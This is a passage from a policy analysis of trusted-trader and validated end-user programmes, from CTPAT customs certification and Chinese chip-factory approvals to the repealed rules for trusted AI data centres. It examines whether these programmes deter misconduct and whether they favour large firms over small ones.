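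CT Strategies, which sells help with CTPAT membership, reports in *CTPAT Insights* (2025) that 56 percent of respondents believed they would lose business outside the programme. The figure appears under a heading about whether the benefits are still worth it in 2025, but it comes from the 2020 survey. The original figure counted only losses of at least 10 percent and left out the quarter of respondents who weren't sure. Among everyone who answered, about 42 percent expected a loss of that size.

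### Customers who insist on certification

Many members join mainly for reasons other than saving time at the border, which is the motive the K/s threshold assumes. In 2007, 63 percent of members other than importers told Diop and Hartman that their customers required them to be certified. Among carriers, the share was 72 percent. Small firms faced this requirement about as often as large ones.

The 2020 answers show that different types of member see the programme quite differently. In the table, a freight consolidator is a company that sells space on ships it doesn't operate. The third column gives the share of members who said business partners' requirements or expectations were at least a very important reason for taking part.

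| Type of member | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits | Partners' demands very important | Will definitely stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | 46% | 13% | 50% | 72% |
| Highway carrier | 54% | 9% | 75% | 87% |
| Foreign manufacturer | 64% | 6% | 71% | 90% |
| Customs broker | 35% | 29% | 66% | 70% |
| Freight consolidator | 34% | 22% | 64% | 71% |

Only 54 percent of highway carriers thought the benefits exceeded the costs, yet 87 percent were certain to stay, probably because they would lose too much business by leaving. About 18 percent expected to lose at least three-quarters of their business without CTPAT, and another 22 percent expected to lose between half and three-quarters. Gina and colleagues call members' reluctance to leave "a testament to the value of CTPAT", but they also say that leaving isn't a reasonable option for many companies. They trace much of the pressure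 to the car industry, where factories that keep little stock want carriers that can use the dedicated border lanes and so require certification in their contracts.

Certification can be worth its cost even if it saves nothing at the border, because some customers require it. Suppose a trucking company has revenue of $1 million, a 5% profit margin, and gets half its work from such customers. They bring in $25,000 of profit a year, which covers the median certification cost of $14,500. A company half that size would earn only $12,500 from the same share of its work, so it would lose money on certification unless it could comply for less than that.

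These contracts also make losing the status much worse for small carriers than for large importers, for whom suspension is a fairly mild penalty. Small carriers often depend on one or two contracts, which they can lose immediately if a security breach leads to the loss of their certification. Gina and colleagues describe companies that then went out of business or retreated to domestic haulage. In the deterrence condition, L is therefore very large for a small carrier with one certified customer but modest for the importer, which usually has contracts with many carriers and can switch.

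Small carriers can also lose their status more easily. Firms that lost it in 2018 and 2019 did so mostly because of smuggling and other incidents, but some had not finished the yearly review of their security profile, had let their online account lapse, or had too little documentation at a validation visit. A company with a compliance department seldom makes these mistakes, but an owner who drives the only truck and runs the business from home easily could.

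The same pressure could arise in AI compute even if no rule required VEU status. If large AI companies rented only from cloud providers with that status, a small provider would need it to win their business, regardless of how much the status saved on licences.

### Whether firms outside the programme lose

In theory, non-members are worse off at the port if officers spend the time they save on members searching everyone else. There is little evidence that this has happened in the United States. *Small firms fail to see benefits of joining C-TPAT*, by Gillis, reports that Mike Laden, who ran a trade consultancy, had found no appreciable increase in inspections of non-members compared with members. Laden regarded this as a failure of the programme and wanted non-members to face 50 percent more examinations. If he was right, members' privileges were not leading to more inspections of non-members,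 and members were getting little for their money.

Members' reports are mixed. In 2007, 35 percent of importers said that CTPAT had reduced their inspections, by about half on average. Of all members, 26 percent said that CBP released their cargo faster, 50 percent saw no change, and 12 percent said it took longer. CBP's data can't settle the matter, because CBP was unable to provide examination rates when Gina and colleagues asked for them.

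Interviews with 35 CBP staff at four ports suggest that members sometimes get lighter checks because some officers thought they weren't allowed to examine members' shipments, and others found it too much trouble to justify an examination. If this was common, members benefited from officers' reluctance rather than a careful ranking of risk, and a non-member with equally good security had no way to earn the same treatment.

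There is better evidence that outsiders lose business to members. In Diop and Hartman's survey, about 17 percent of members other than importers said that joining had brought them more customers, with an average increase of 35 percent among those firms. Another 69 percent reported no change. Certification creates little new freight, so certified carriers probably took most of their new customers from other carriers. That fits the reports of customers requiring a certificate. However, none of these surveys reached the carriers that lost customers, so the size of their losses is unknown.

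The only survey here aimed at small firms in general is very weak. Trade Bridge International, an association of small and medium-sized traders, emailed about 8,000 people when CTPAT had some 7,800 members, and received a little over 100 replies. The response rate was barely more than 1 percent, so the answers may come mostly from people with a complaint. Gillis reports that 37 percent said they lacked the time, money or both to apply. About 55 percent of firms with fewer than 500 employees could not work out what the benefits were.

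More than half of the firms said that neither CBP nor their customs broker had ever invited them to join. Eligible importers don't need an invitation, so this suggests that firms hadn't heard much about the programme, not that CBP kept them out. More than 80 percent had not read the cost-benefit analysis on CBP's website. Leslie August, the association's secretary general, therefore asked CBP and the brokers for better outreach. But a firm that ships twice a month could be right not to join even if it fully understood CTPAT.

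*C-TPAT five years on* (2008) examined whether small American traders had to either join or lose out to bigger companies, and concluded that they apparently did not. That seems right for small importers, since importers expected to lose less business than any other type of member if they left, and many do leave. The choice is much harsher for a small carrier whose customers run their supply chains around certified trucks.

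### Small firms that gain, and attempts to help them

Small firms do join, and some benefit. About a third of members in 2007 had revenue under $10 million. Evidence from China's published tax ratings suggests that an official mark of reliability helps unknown firms more than well-known ones. Several carriers in the 2020 survey said they had joined to find more clients or attract better drivers.

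Even so, the smallest members seem to gain less than medium-sized ones. In 2007, 25 percent of members with revenue under $10 million said that CTPAT had made their shipments more predictable, compared with 37 percent of those with revenue between $10 million and $100 million. A 2014 CBP publication, summarised by Gina and colleagues, also reports that larger companies rate the benefits more highly than smaller ones. Highway carriers had the highest costs of any member type in every category of implementation, which is a problem because so many of them had little choice about joining.

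CBP tries to keep costs down. It charges no fee, whereas Mexico charges its members every year. CBP's specialists can accept different ways of meeting the same criterion, and they are trained to find cheap solutions for companies with little money. A firm with two trucks might need only a locked yard and a careful log, where a large depot would need cameras and guards. In 2020, some members complained that specialists did not allow enough for a company's size, and that one specialist would demand what another had waived. This inconsistency probably hurts small firms without compliance staff most, because they can't easily tell in advance what they will have to buy.

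Validating companies by video might also save small firms money. In 2020, 44 percent of members thought specialists could do this effectively, and another 42 percent thought it might work, depending on how CBP did it. Most of the specialists interviewed disagreed, and some said an early trial had gone badly. Their main doubt was whether a video call could check a high-risk supply chain. Gina and colleagues recommend trying it with low-risk members, but small firms are not necessarily low-risk.

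The customs rule that takes effect in January 2027, by contrast, gives foreign importers and their brokers a legal reason to have trusted-trader status. CBP justifies the rule by pointing to unpaid money. According to Newsroom America, its audits found $1.16 billion in revenue lost from foreign importers between January 2020 and August 2026, of which CBP recovered about $35.7 million, or 3 percent.

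Brokers will do much of the compliance work. Before filing for a client, a broker must check company charters and financial statements to confirm that the client counts as American, and must keep the records for five years. A broker without CTPAT validation must stop filing for clients that don't qualify. A validated broker may keep filing for them, but must itself act as the importer if the foreign client neither owns nor is buying the goods. Brokers can ask for more time, but only until 6 May 2027.

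The rule will probably favour brokers that already have the status, because foreign importers without validation will have to use them. Brokers were among the least satisfied members in 2020, and nearly a quarter had considered leaving. In 2018 and 2019, 67 brokers withdrew from CTPAT and 21 joined. Any of the 67 that still handle unvalidated foreign importers must now either reapply or give up those clients.

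## The first validated end users: chip factories in China

BIS created VEU status in June 2007 for factories in China, which are the closest precedent for trusted AI data centres. American inspectors could not easily reach the equipment once it arrived, and the same would be true of equipment in data centres.

The rule that created the status, BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), also added a licence requirement for 31 kinds of goods meant for military use in China. BIS had planned to cover 47, but cut the list partly because Chinese buyers could get some of the goods elsewhere.

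Mario Mancuso, who then ran BIS, said in a speech published the following February that VEU status was meant to make trade with civilian firms easier and free officials to look harder at buyers they knew less about (BIS, 2008). He also called it "a powerful market-based incentive for compliance", because firms that handled American goods carefully would get them faster, and their competitors might improve their own conduct to earn the same treatment. These are the same targeting and deterrence arguments made for customs programmes.

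### Five firms with long records

BIS approved five firms in October 2007, three of which could receive equipment or materials for making chips. The table combines names from the Taipei Times (2008) with details from GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), an audit of the programme.

| Firm | Ownership | Chipmaking equipment or materials |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials China | Subsidiary of an American equipment maker | Yes |
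| Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) | Shares traded in New York and Hong Kong | Yes |
| Shanghai Hua Hong NEC | Joint venture, partly Chinese-owned | Yes |
| National Semiconductor | American chipmaker with plants in China | No |
| BHA Aerocomposite Parts | Boeing, Hexcel and the Chinese state aircraft maker AVIC I | No |

These firms accounted for 150 licences between 2002 and 2006, according to BIS's *New BIS Program Changes Export Rules on Targeted Products* (2007), or about six a year each. In 2006 they imported $54.3 million of American goods under licence, about 18 percent of all licensed exports to China.

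Commerce Department staff checked each firm's ownership, licensing history and compliance plan, and looked for past violations. Engineers considered whether the goods the firm wanted suited its business, and intelligence agencies vetted the firm. The committee of departments then had to approve the firm unanimously, although a majority was enough to withdraw approval. An approval covered listed goods at listed sites and had no expiry date, whereas an ordinary licence generally lasted two years. Commerce also set conditions for each firm, which could include limits on the type of chip it made. It keeps those conditions confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a firm is keeping to them.

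The committee approved the five without visiting them because its members already knew them from their licensing records, which a new factory would not have had.

Commerce also designed the status with large customers in mind. It expected that adding a second group of five firms, for a total of ten, would raise the share of licensed trade covered from 18 to 40 percent. Commerce told GAO that one advantage of the programme was that validated firms would be able to get American goods more easily than their domestic competitors. It therefore intended the gap between members and outsiders, which customs officials usually treat as a side effect.

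Firms made little use of the status at first. By June 2008, only one of the three firms approved for chip equipment had received any under it. In the programme's first nine months, about 6 percent of American chip-equipment exports to China used the status, and BIS issued three licences for goods that exporters could have sent without one. One firm told GAO it was still upgrading its administrative systems, and another blamed an industry slump. Some suppliers preferred their existing licences because Commerce had asked validated firms to get a statement from the Chinese government about their shipments, which the VEU rules didn't require.

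### The objection to military owners

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a non-profit group, argued in *In China We Trust?* (January 2008) that two of the five firms should never have qualified. It traced a majority of Hua Hong NEC's ownership, through a chain of companies, to China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes military electronics. The State Department had sanctioned another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries in 2006 under a law on arms sales to Iran and Syria. BHA's part-owner AVIC I built fighters and bombers for the Chinese air force, and the American government had fined both Boeing and Hexcel over export violations.

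The Wisconsin Project also described how a validated firm could divert goods by importing far more of a controlled item than its own production needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. Exporters would report the shipments only once a year, perhaps long after the goods were in use, and the only penalty might be the loss of VEU status. Hua Hong's list included a pressure gauge for chip plants that uranium enrichment plants also need in large numbers.

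Commerce replied that the approved firms had already been receiving the same technologies under licence. According to domain-b's *New US export controls on China too liberal, say hawks* (2008), Mancuso defended the selection as "a much, much finer sift" and pointed out that four departments had approved the firms and that monitoring would continue. In his February speech, he added that staff checked whether an applicant had ever diverted American technology, including to its own corporate affiliates.

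These replies address the firms' past better than the surplus problem. Officials reviewing a licence consider the quantity as well as the buyer, and VEU status removes that review. As a partial remedy, Commerce planned to compare validated firms' records with American export data every six months. A firm that imported three times as many gauges as its output required would probably stand out, but only if Commerce knew how many it required.

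The case against BHA was weaker than the case against Hua Hong. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, wrote in *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (Export Law Blog, 2008) that Hua Hong's approval was clearly problematic. But he noted that AVIC I owned only a third of BHA, and that the violations by Boeing and Hexcel had not involved illegal exports to the Chinese military.

The Wisconsin Project did not object to SMIC, the approved firm that later got into the most trouble. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry. SMIC denied having military ties. The public accusation did not involve a machine leaving an approved plant.

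A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, can keep every machine at its approved site and still sell chips to a forbidden customer. A data centre that rents out computing power has the same weakness. Commerce partly anticipated this problem in 2007, when it expected validated firms to be able to track customer orders so that visiting officials could verify their customer lists.

### Inspections that needed China's consent

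US officials had to visit a factory to check its customer list. In October 2007, the month BIS approved the first five firms, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. The ministry also asked the US Commerce Department not to approve more firms until the two governments had agreed on how visits would work.

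The validated firms had promised to accept American inspectors, but they could not do so without the ministry's consent, which BIS had not secured before launching the programme.

GAO audited the programme between October 2007 and September 2008 and found that Commerce had no agreement with China for VEU visits and no final procedure for choosing which firms to visit or for conducting the visits. Commerce's export control officer in Beijing said she didn't know how a visit would work. Commerce had asked to make a visit under a 2004 understanding that covered checks on ordinary licensed shipments, but the two governments agreed to postpone it while they negotiated. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until Commerce had an agreement and procedures.

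Commerce rejected the audit's premise, arguing that the classified 2004 understanding already covered every export-control inspection in China and that Chinese officials shared this view. It wanted a new agreement only to spare firms some paperwork. It already had general procedures for checks, and thought the details of each visit should depend on the factory. Commerce also objected to the word "trusted", because firms qualified by passing a screening. GAO answered that Commerce officials had used the word themselves, including in testimony to Congress that April.

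On the main point, GAO had the stronger argument. The 2004 understanding worked only if a firm volunteered to get a statement from the Chinese government, and a firm with something to hide would be the least likely to do so. Mancuso had also said in February that "the ability to conduct meaningful on-site visits" would be critical to Commerce's long-term support for VEU. In BIS's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (December 2008), he maintained that the lack of agreed VEU procedures posed no security risk, though he was considering suspending the programme because of it. He added that Commerce had recently carried out checks in China under the existing framework.

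Ordinary licensing also had weak checks after shipment, so VEU status mainly removed the careful review before shipment. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chip equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them (62 percent) required a check after delivery. Commerce would not let GAO publish the number of checks it made, but GAO described them as limited.

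By then the programme had nearly stopped. The Washington trade newsletter WTTL reported in *Mancuso Says BIS May Suspend VEU Program for China* (2008) that BIS had approved no new firms since at least May 2008. According to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, BIS also reportedly stopped accepting applications and disbanded the office that coordinated the committee's work.

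The US and Chinese governments agreed on 12 January 2009, eight days before President Obama took office, that BIS could audit the compliance records of validated firms and interview their employees, according to WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009). The older understanding had allowed only physical checks of goods. GAO closed both of its recommendations as implemented after Commerce officials reported that on-site reviews had begun.

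The United States could therefore inspect factories in China, but only after 15 months of negotiation and on terms the Chinese government had accepted. The agreement is classified, and GAO's follow-up does not give the number of visits or their results, so anyone relying on this precedent has to assume that the visits were thorough.

China had a reason to settle because its own factories wanted the goods. A country hosting American-approved data centres would have a similar reason, but it might dislike foreign officials reading a list of who rents computing power on its territory.

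### A warehouse in Beijing

In April 2009 BIS approved a sixth firm, Aviza Technology China, to receive goods at five sites. One was a warehouse in a building on Fuxing Road in Beijing. The same building housed the arms-exporting subsidiary of China Electronics Corporation that had been under American sanctions until the previous December, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program*. The warehouse's owner had once belonged to that subsidiary and said it had cut all ties in 2005, but at least 70 shipments reached the United States in 2008 under the owner's old name, which included the subsidiary's initials.

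Representative Edward Markey raised the matter at a House hearing in June. Matthew Borman, a BIS official, replied that he did not believe any validated firm had been under sanctions. He said that Aviza had a history of approved licences and that American officials had visited it and checked its earlier shipments after delivery, according to WTTL's *GAO Probe Claims Loophole in U.S. Export Controls* (2009). These points did not address Markey's complaint, which was about who controlled the warehouse.

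The episode shows that VEU status depends on vetting places as well as companies. A careful firm may store controlled goods in a building that someone else owns, much as a cloud company may rent space in another firm's data centre. The Wisconsin Project's account does not show that goods went missing from the warehouse, and its objections in 2008 also concerned the risk of diversion, not a known case. GAO described no diversion by a validated firm either, but only one of the three chip firms had used the status by 2008, so there had been little to divert. The public record is too thin to show whether the approved factories followed the rules or officials missed violations.

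### How few firms qualified

The programme stayed small after it resumed. China had six approved firms in the spring of 2009, and BIS was considering three to five more, according to *BIS Revives VEU Export Program for China and India*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump. India was also eligible, but its companies showed so little interest that in March 2008 Commerce promised to explain the benefits to them. BIS approved the first Indian firm in July 2009.

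The approved firms were large companies, their subsidiaries or joint ventures with them. This is only weak evidence that the programme entrenched incumbents, because chipmaking needs equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars and has few small firms to exclude. But it does suggest that a programme requiring a long licensing record and an extensive compliance system will have very few members, even when it is open to a whole industry. The market for AI data centres has many more small entrants than chipmaking had in 2007, so the same criteria would probably exclude more firms there.

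BIS also expanded some existing approvals. In October 2015, it added a new site and a new item to the approval of Applied Materials China, and one item to that of Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), according to its *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2015). AMEC is a Chinese maker of chip equipment that GAO's auditors had met with in 2008 while studying how far China could supply its own tools.

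### From civilian use to advanced chips

In 2007, BIS wanted to keep American equipment out of military hands, so a factory that made only civilian products could be a safe customer. But with the export controls of October 2022, it aimed to stop China from producing advanced chips at all.

BIS explained its reasoning again in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). China's strategy of "military-civil fusion" seeks to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so BIS treated an independent Chinese chip industry as a military concern in itself. On that view, a Chinese factory can't earn trust by serving only civilian customers, though this had been one of the main criteria for VEU status.

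The controls created difficulties for Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean memory-chip makers whose large plants in China depended on American tools. BIS first gave them permission to continue for one year, then in October 2023 replaced it with an open-ended authorisation under the VEU programme. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, received VEU status for its Nanjing plant in 2024. By that November, BIS's rules on VEU status allowed it to exempt named validated firms from some of the new restrictions, including limits on Americans helping Chinese plants make certain chips.

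This made the status far more valuable. The first validated firms had saved paperwork on goods they could already get under licence, whereas Samsung and SK Hynix were getting dependable access to equipment that BIS now meant to deny to their Chinese competitors. If the threat of losing a privilege makes firms follow the rules, it should have worked best on these two.

### Withdrawals in 2024 and 2025

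BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) removed three Chinese firms from the programme with effect from 2 December 2024 and added many Chinese organisations to the Entity List. BIS presented the wider package as a response to China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, including its support for domestic equipment makers. Nine years earlier, BIS had widened its approval of one such equipment maker, AMEC.

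In 2025 BIS removed three more names: Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). Intel had already sold the Dalian plant to SK hynix. BIS announced the change at the end of August, effective 31 December. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose its status on the same day. BIS described the arrangement as a loophole that had put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. It did not accuse the companies of diverting anything.

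BIS also said it intended to license whatever the existing plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It then gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC annual approvals for 2026. BIS clearly did not want to close the plants, which supply a good deal of the world's memory chips. If one of these companies had broken the rules, it could reasonably have expected BIS to be similarly cautious.

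Officials publicly attributed the removals in 2024 and 2025 to changes of policy. They may also have had private concerns about particular firms, since they can use classified intelligence when they review the status. But from the public reasons, other validated firms would have learned that they could lose their status without doing anything wrong, and they would have seen no clear example of a firm losing it for misconduct.

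That weakens the deterrence condition, because a firm has less to lose if the privilege may soon end anyway. Suppose VEU status is worth 10 a year to a firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year. If the firm keeps the status for as long as it complies, the status is worth 200. If the government also has a one-in-three chance each year of ending it for unrelated reasons, it is worth only about 26. With the compliance cost of 10 and the fine of 50 used earlier, and certain loss of status for a firm that is caught, the inspection rate needed to keep the firm compliant rises from 4 percent in the first case to 13 percent in the second.

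The one-in-three figure is a guess. The open-ended authorisation for Samsung and SK Hynix lasted a little over two years, but Applied Materials China was still gaining privileges eight years after its approval. Firms may also behave well to protect their ordinary licences, which they would need if they lost validated end-user status.

Yearly approvals might discipline firms better than a permanent status, because officials can consider a firm's conduct at each renewal. But they make it harder for firms to plan. Two validated firms told GAO in 2008 that the status helped them plan for the long term by removing some of the uncertainty about licences. A company deciding where to build a data centre, with chips it hopes to use for years, would want the same assurance.

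## The rules written for AI data centres

BIS involved the host government in its data centre programme from the start, which it had not done with the Chinese factories. The rule that created Data Center VEU appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 2 October 2024. The committee reviewing an application would consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the chips. An operator also needed its government to raise the matter with the Commerce and State Departments. BIS did not specify that the assurances had to cover inspections, but the operator itself had to agree to inspections, as the Chinese factories had.

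An operator's chances therefore depended partly on diplomacy. A cloud company with excellent security could fail because its country's foreign ministry had other priorities. A government is also more likely to lobby Washington for a billion-dollar national project than for a start-up with a few hundred chips.

### What a data centre had to show in 2024

The application required far more information than CTPAT's short form. An operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and disclose any dealings with organisations on American export or sanctions blacklists. It also had to explain how it controlled access to each site and computer system, how it checked its staff, who supplied its network, and how it would investigate and report a security incident.

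A data centre also had to estimate how much computing power each of its intended uses required. This partly answers the Wisconsin Project's old objection about surplus imports. If a data centre requested 10,000 chips and its declared uses needed 6,000, officials could ask about the other 4,000.

BIS set no minimum size or number of years in business, but the committee considered past compliance, which still put new companies at a disadvantage. Each approval covered only one country, so an operator expanding into a second had to apply again.

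Approved operators would have accepted limits that their competitors did not face. For example, BIS listed a ban on supplying computing power above a set threshold to countries of concern as a possible condition. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre that obtained its chips under ordinary licences could rent them to a Chinese company unless its licence conditions forbade it.

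BIS gave little thought to the burden on small operators. It used an existing estimate of 29.4 minutes of paperwork per submission, or less than five hours in total for the ten applications it expected, but a data-centre security plan takes much longer than half an hour to write. American law normally requires agencies to analyse a new rule's effect on small businesses, but export rules can skip the public-comment stage that triggers the analysis, and BIS did not prepare one.

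### No sign of an approval

BIS does not appear to have granted Data Center VEU status to anyone. It adds each validated company and its sites to the regulations, and no listing of a data centre is known. When BIS reviewed the programme's history in January 2025, it described the programme's purpose but named no approved operator. This is strong evidence but not proof, because an operator could have held an approval letter for a while before BIS updated the list.

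Candidates also had little time to get approval. The original programme lasted just over three months before BIS rewrote it in the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new version. During that time, candidates had to wait for their governments to negotiate.

American officials have continued to approve particular buyers by other means. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), in July 2026 BIS improved the export status of the United Arab Emirates, where a planned cluster in Abu Dhabi is to draw five gigawatts of power, but still limited access to AI chips to approved entities.

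The 2024 programme is evidence of what officials wanted to know about a data centre, but it can't show whether trusted operators behave better or whether small ones fail to qualify.

### Three groups of countries and four ways to buy

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but waived the requirement for buyers that BIS considered low-risk.

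The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, formed the favoured group. A company based in one of these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a licence. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The strict rules for China and other embargoed countries did not change. All other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, were placed in a middle tier.

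BIS set the limits for the middle tier in total processing performance (TPP), which the table converts into numbers of Nvidia H200s, a widely used AI processor. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the controls always applied.

| Route for a middle-tier country | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Limit in H200s |
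|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Each buyer without ties to an embargoed country | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | All buyers from outside the allied group, together | 790 million in total through 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user (NVEU) | Each approved company, in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
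| Universal validated end user (UVEU) | Approved companies based in the allied group | 7 percent of the company's own computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

An approved NVEU could therefore own 320,000 H200s in a country in 2027, more than six times as many as all the country's unapproved buyers could own combined. BIS intended this gap and said the low country allocation would encourage companies to qualify. A host government could double the allocation by giving the United States security assurances, but the doubled allocation would still be less than a third of one approved company's limit.

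The gap makes L, the value of the status in the deterrence condition, very large. An operator with 200,000 chips that lost its approval could have expanded only by competing for the country's remaining share of 50,000. But a rival that couldn't qualify would have faced the same limit from the start, however careful it was.

BIS wanted even approved companies in the middle tier to stay behind the leaders. It based the NVEU figures on the clusters it expected developers to need for the largest models, and set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind that level.

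The small-order exception was generous for a university or a young company, which could have built up 5,100 H200s over three years without a licence. The buyer had to certify that its orders were within the yearly limit, and the exporter had to send that certificate to BIS. But the exception did not cover sales through distributors, so the many small firms that buy servers from local dealers would have had to find exporters willing to sell to them directly.

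The rule was also harder on data centres that divide their work among several companies, because if one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. A large company that owned and ran everything would have applied once, while a small operator using an investor's chips would have needed the investor to qualify too.

### The security baseline

UVEUs and NVEUs had to meet the same security requirements, whatever their size. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces them from the federal code. Data centres had to comply with FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data, plus nine further controls. An independent assessor had to confirm this every year, and only assessors that had already certified a cloud provider at that level qualified. This would probably have limited the choice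 of assessors and kept their fees high.

The rules banned windows in server rooms and required each site to have either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies based there.

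The ownership rules slightly favoured established companies. An operator had to report any stake held by an investor from an embargoed country, except holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed mainly on an allied country's stock exchange. A private start-up therefore had to report such stakes of any size.

Several requirements dealt with the theft of model weights. Operators had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection with access to the weights. If someone could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For one terabyte of weights, this rule covered any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary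 home internet line.

The guidelines were more open to new companies than the 2024 criteria. An operator needed either a track record of meeting security standards and export law or "a credible plan" to do so. CTPAT requires a shipping history and offers no such alternative. The plan would still have had to cover assessors, guards and staff vetting, and much of that expense is the same for a site with 1,000 chips as for one with 50,000. BIS set a deadline of 15 January 2026 for the main computer-security and staffing requirements, but abandoned the rule before then.

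Like the 2024 rules, the guidelines set no standard for testing or releasing an operator's own models, but they barred operators from training the most advanced closed models in middle-tier countries without permission, and from supporting weapons work or repression. Developers had to protect their weights from slow leaks, but the guidelines expressly exempted intentional publication. BIS judged at the time that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

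After approval, operators had to count their chips at each site twice a year, keep records for five years and tell BIS if they failed to meet any requirement. Breaches "may result" in revocation, nationally or worldwide, but BIS did not define which breaches would. GAO criticised CBP for similar discretion in CTPAT. Approved companies could also publish a corporate address instead of a data centre's location. The Wisconsin Project had been able to question the warehouse in Beijing because its address was public.

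### The 7 percent limit

A UVEU could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there. BIS counted the chips of a company's parent and subsidiaries as well as its own.

If all chips were identical, an operator with 1,000,000 of them could have placed 70,000 in one middle-tier country, and an operator with 20,000 could have placed 1,400. An operator needed about 13 chips elsewhere for each chip in the country, so a site with 5,000 chips required a total of about 71,400. The smaller operator would have had to more than triple in size before opening one. If both operators had grown by half, the larger one's limit would have risen by 35,000 chips and the smaller one's by 700.

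Because the limit was a share of an operator's installed base, only very large UVEUs could have built large sites in the middle tier. Better security would not have let a small operator do so.

However, a small operator from an allied country could apply for national status instead of becoming a UVEU. National status came with a fixed allocation. In early 2025, the operator with 20,000 chips could have put up to 40,000 H200s in one country as an NVEU, almost 29 times its limit as a UVEU. BIS also said it would presume approval of ordinary licence applications from companies based in the allied group.

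Large operators, too, would soon have been able to place more chips in a country under the fixed allocation. The operator with a million H200s could have placed 70,000 in a country as a UVEU, compared with 80,000 as an NVEU by the third quarter of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. By 2027, the 7 percent limit would have exceeded the fixed allocation only for a company with more than about 4.6 million H200s.

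The main advantage of universal status was that one approval covered most of the world. The holder had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre, but didn't have to apply again. An NVEU's approval covered only one country, and that country's government had to have an arrangement with the United States. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status through no fault of its own, as Samsung and SK Hynix did when American policy changed.

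The 7 percent limit is therefore weaker evidence of entrenchment than it first appears from the arithmetic. It would have hurt a medium-sized company that wanted modest sites in many countries and could not afford a separate application in each. A company planning one foreign data centre would have had little reason to accept it. BIS never processed an application, so we cannot know how freely it would have granted national status to small firms.

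### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Industry and allied governments had both protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). But BIS did not change the regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) noted that the rule was still in the federal code, and CustomsMobile's copy of the code still included the security guidelines for becoming a trusted data centre in late August 2026.

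The Diffusion Rule was formally repealed on 19 November 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS said that the rule "has never been enforced". The repeal also ended the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release whose title uses the administration's new term for AI, attributes the writing of the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Neither account suggests that the industry wrote the rule, but neither excludes its influence on the details.

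The fate of the original Data Center VEU is less clear. BIS had created it in a separate rule, so repealing the Diffusion Rule did not have to abolish it. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the section of the regulations containing it, and BIS could have restored the 2024 wording or deleted the data-centre provisions. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, lists the Data Center VEU framework among the things BIS removed, but elsewhere describes only the end of its caps. Morrison Foerster names two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept, neither of which is data-centre status.

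The programme has therefore probably ended, though the evidence for this is fairly thin. Even if it still formally exists, fewer operators have a reason to apply, because BIS has lifted the worldwide licence requirement and exempted American companies in several of the places where a licence is still required.

### An exemption based on headquarters

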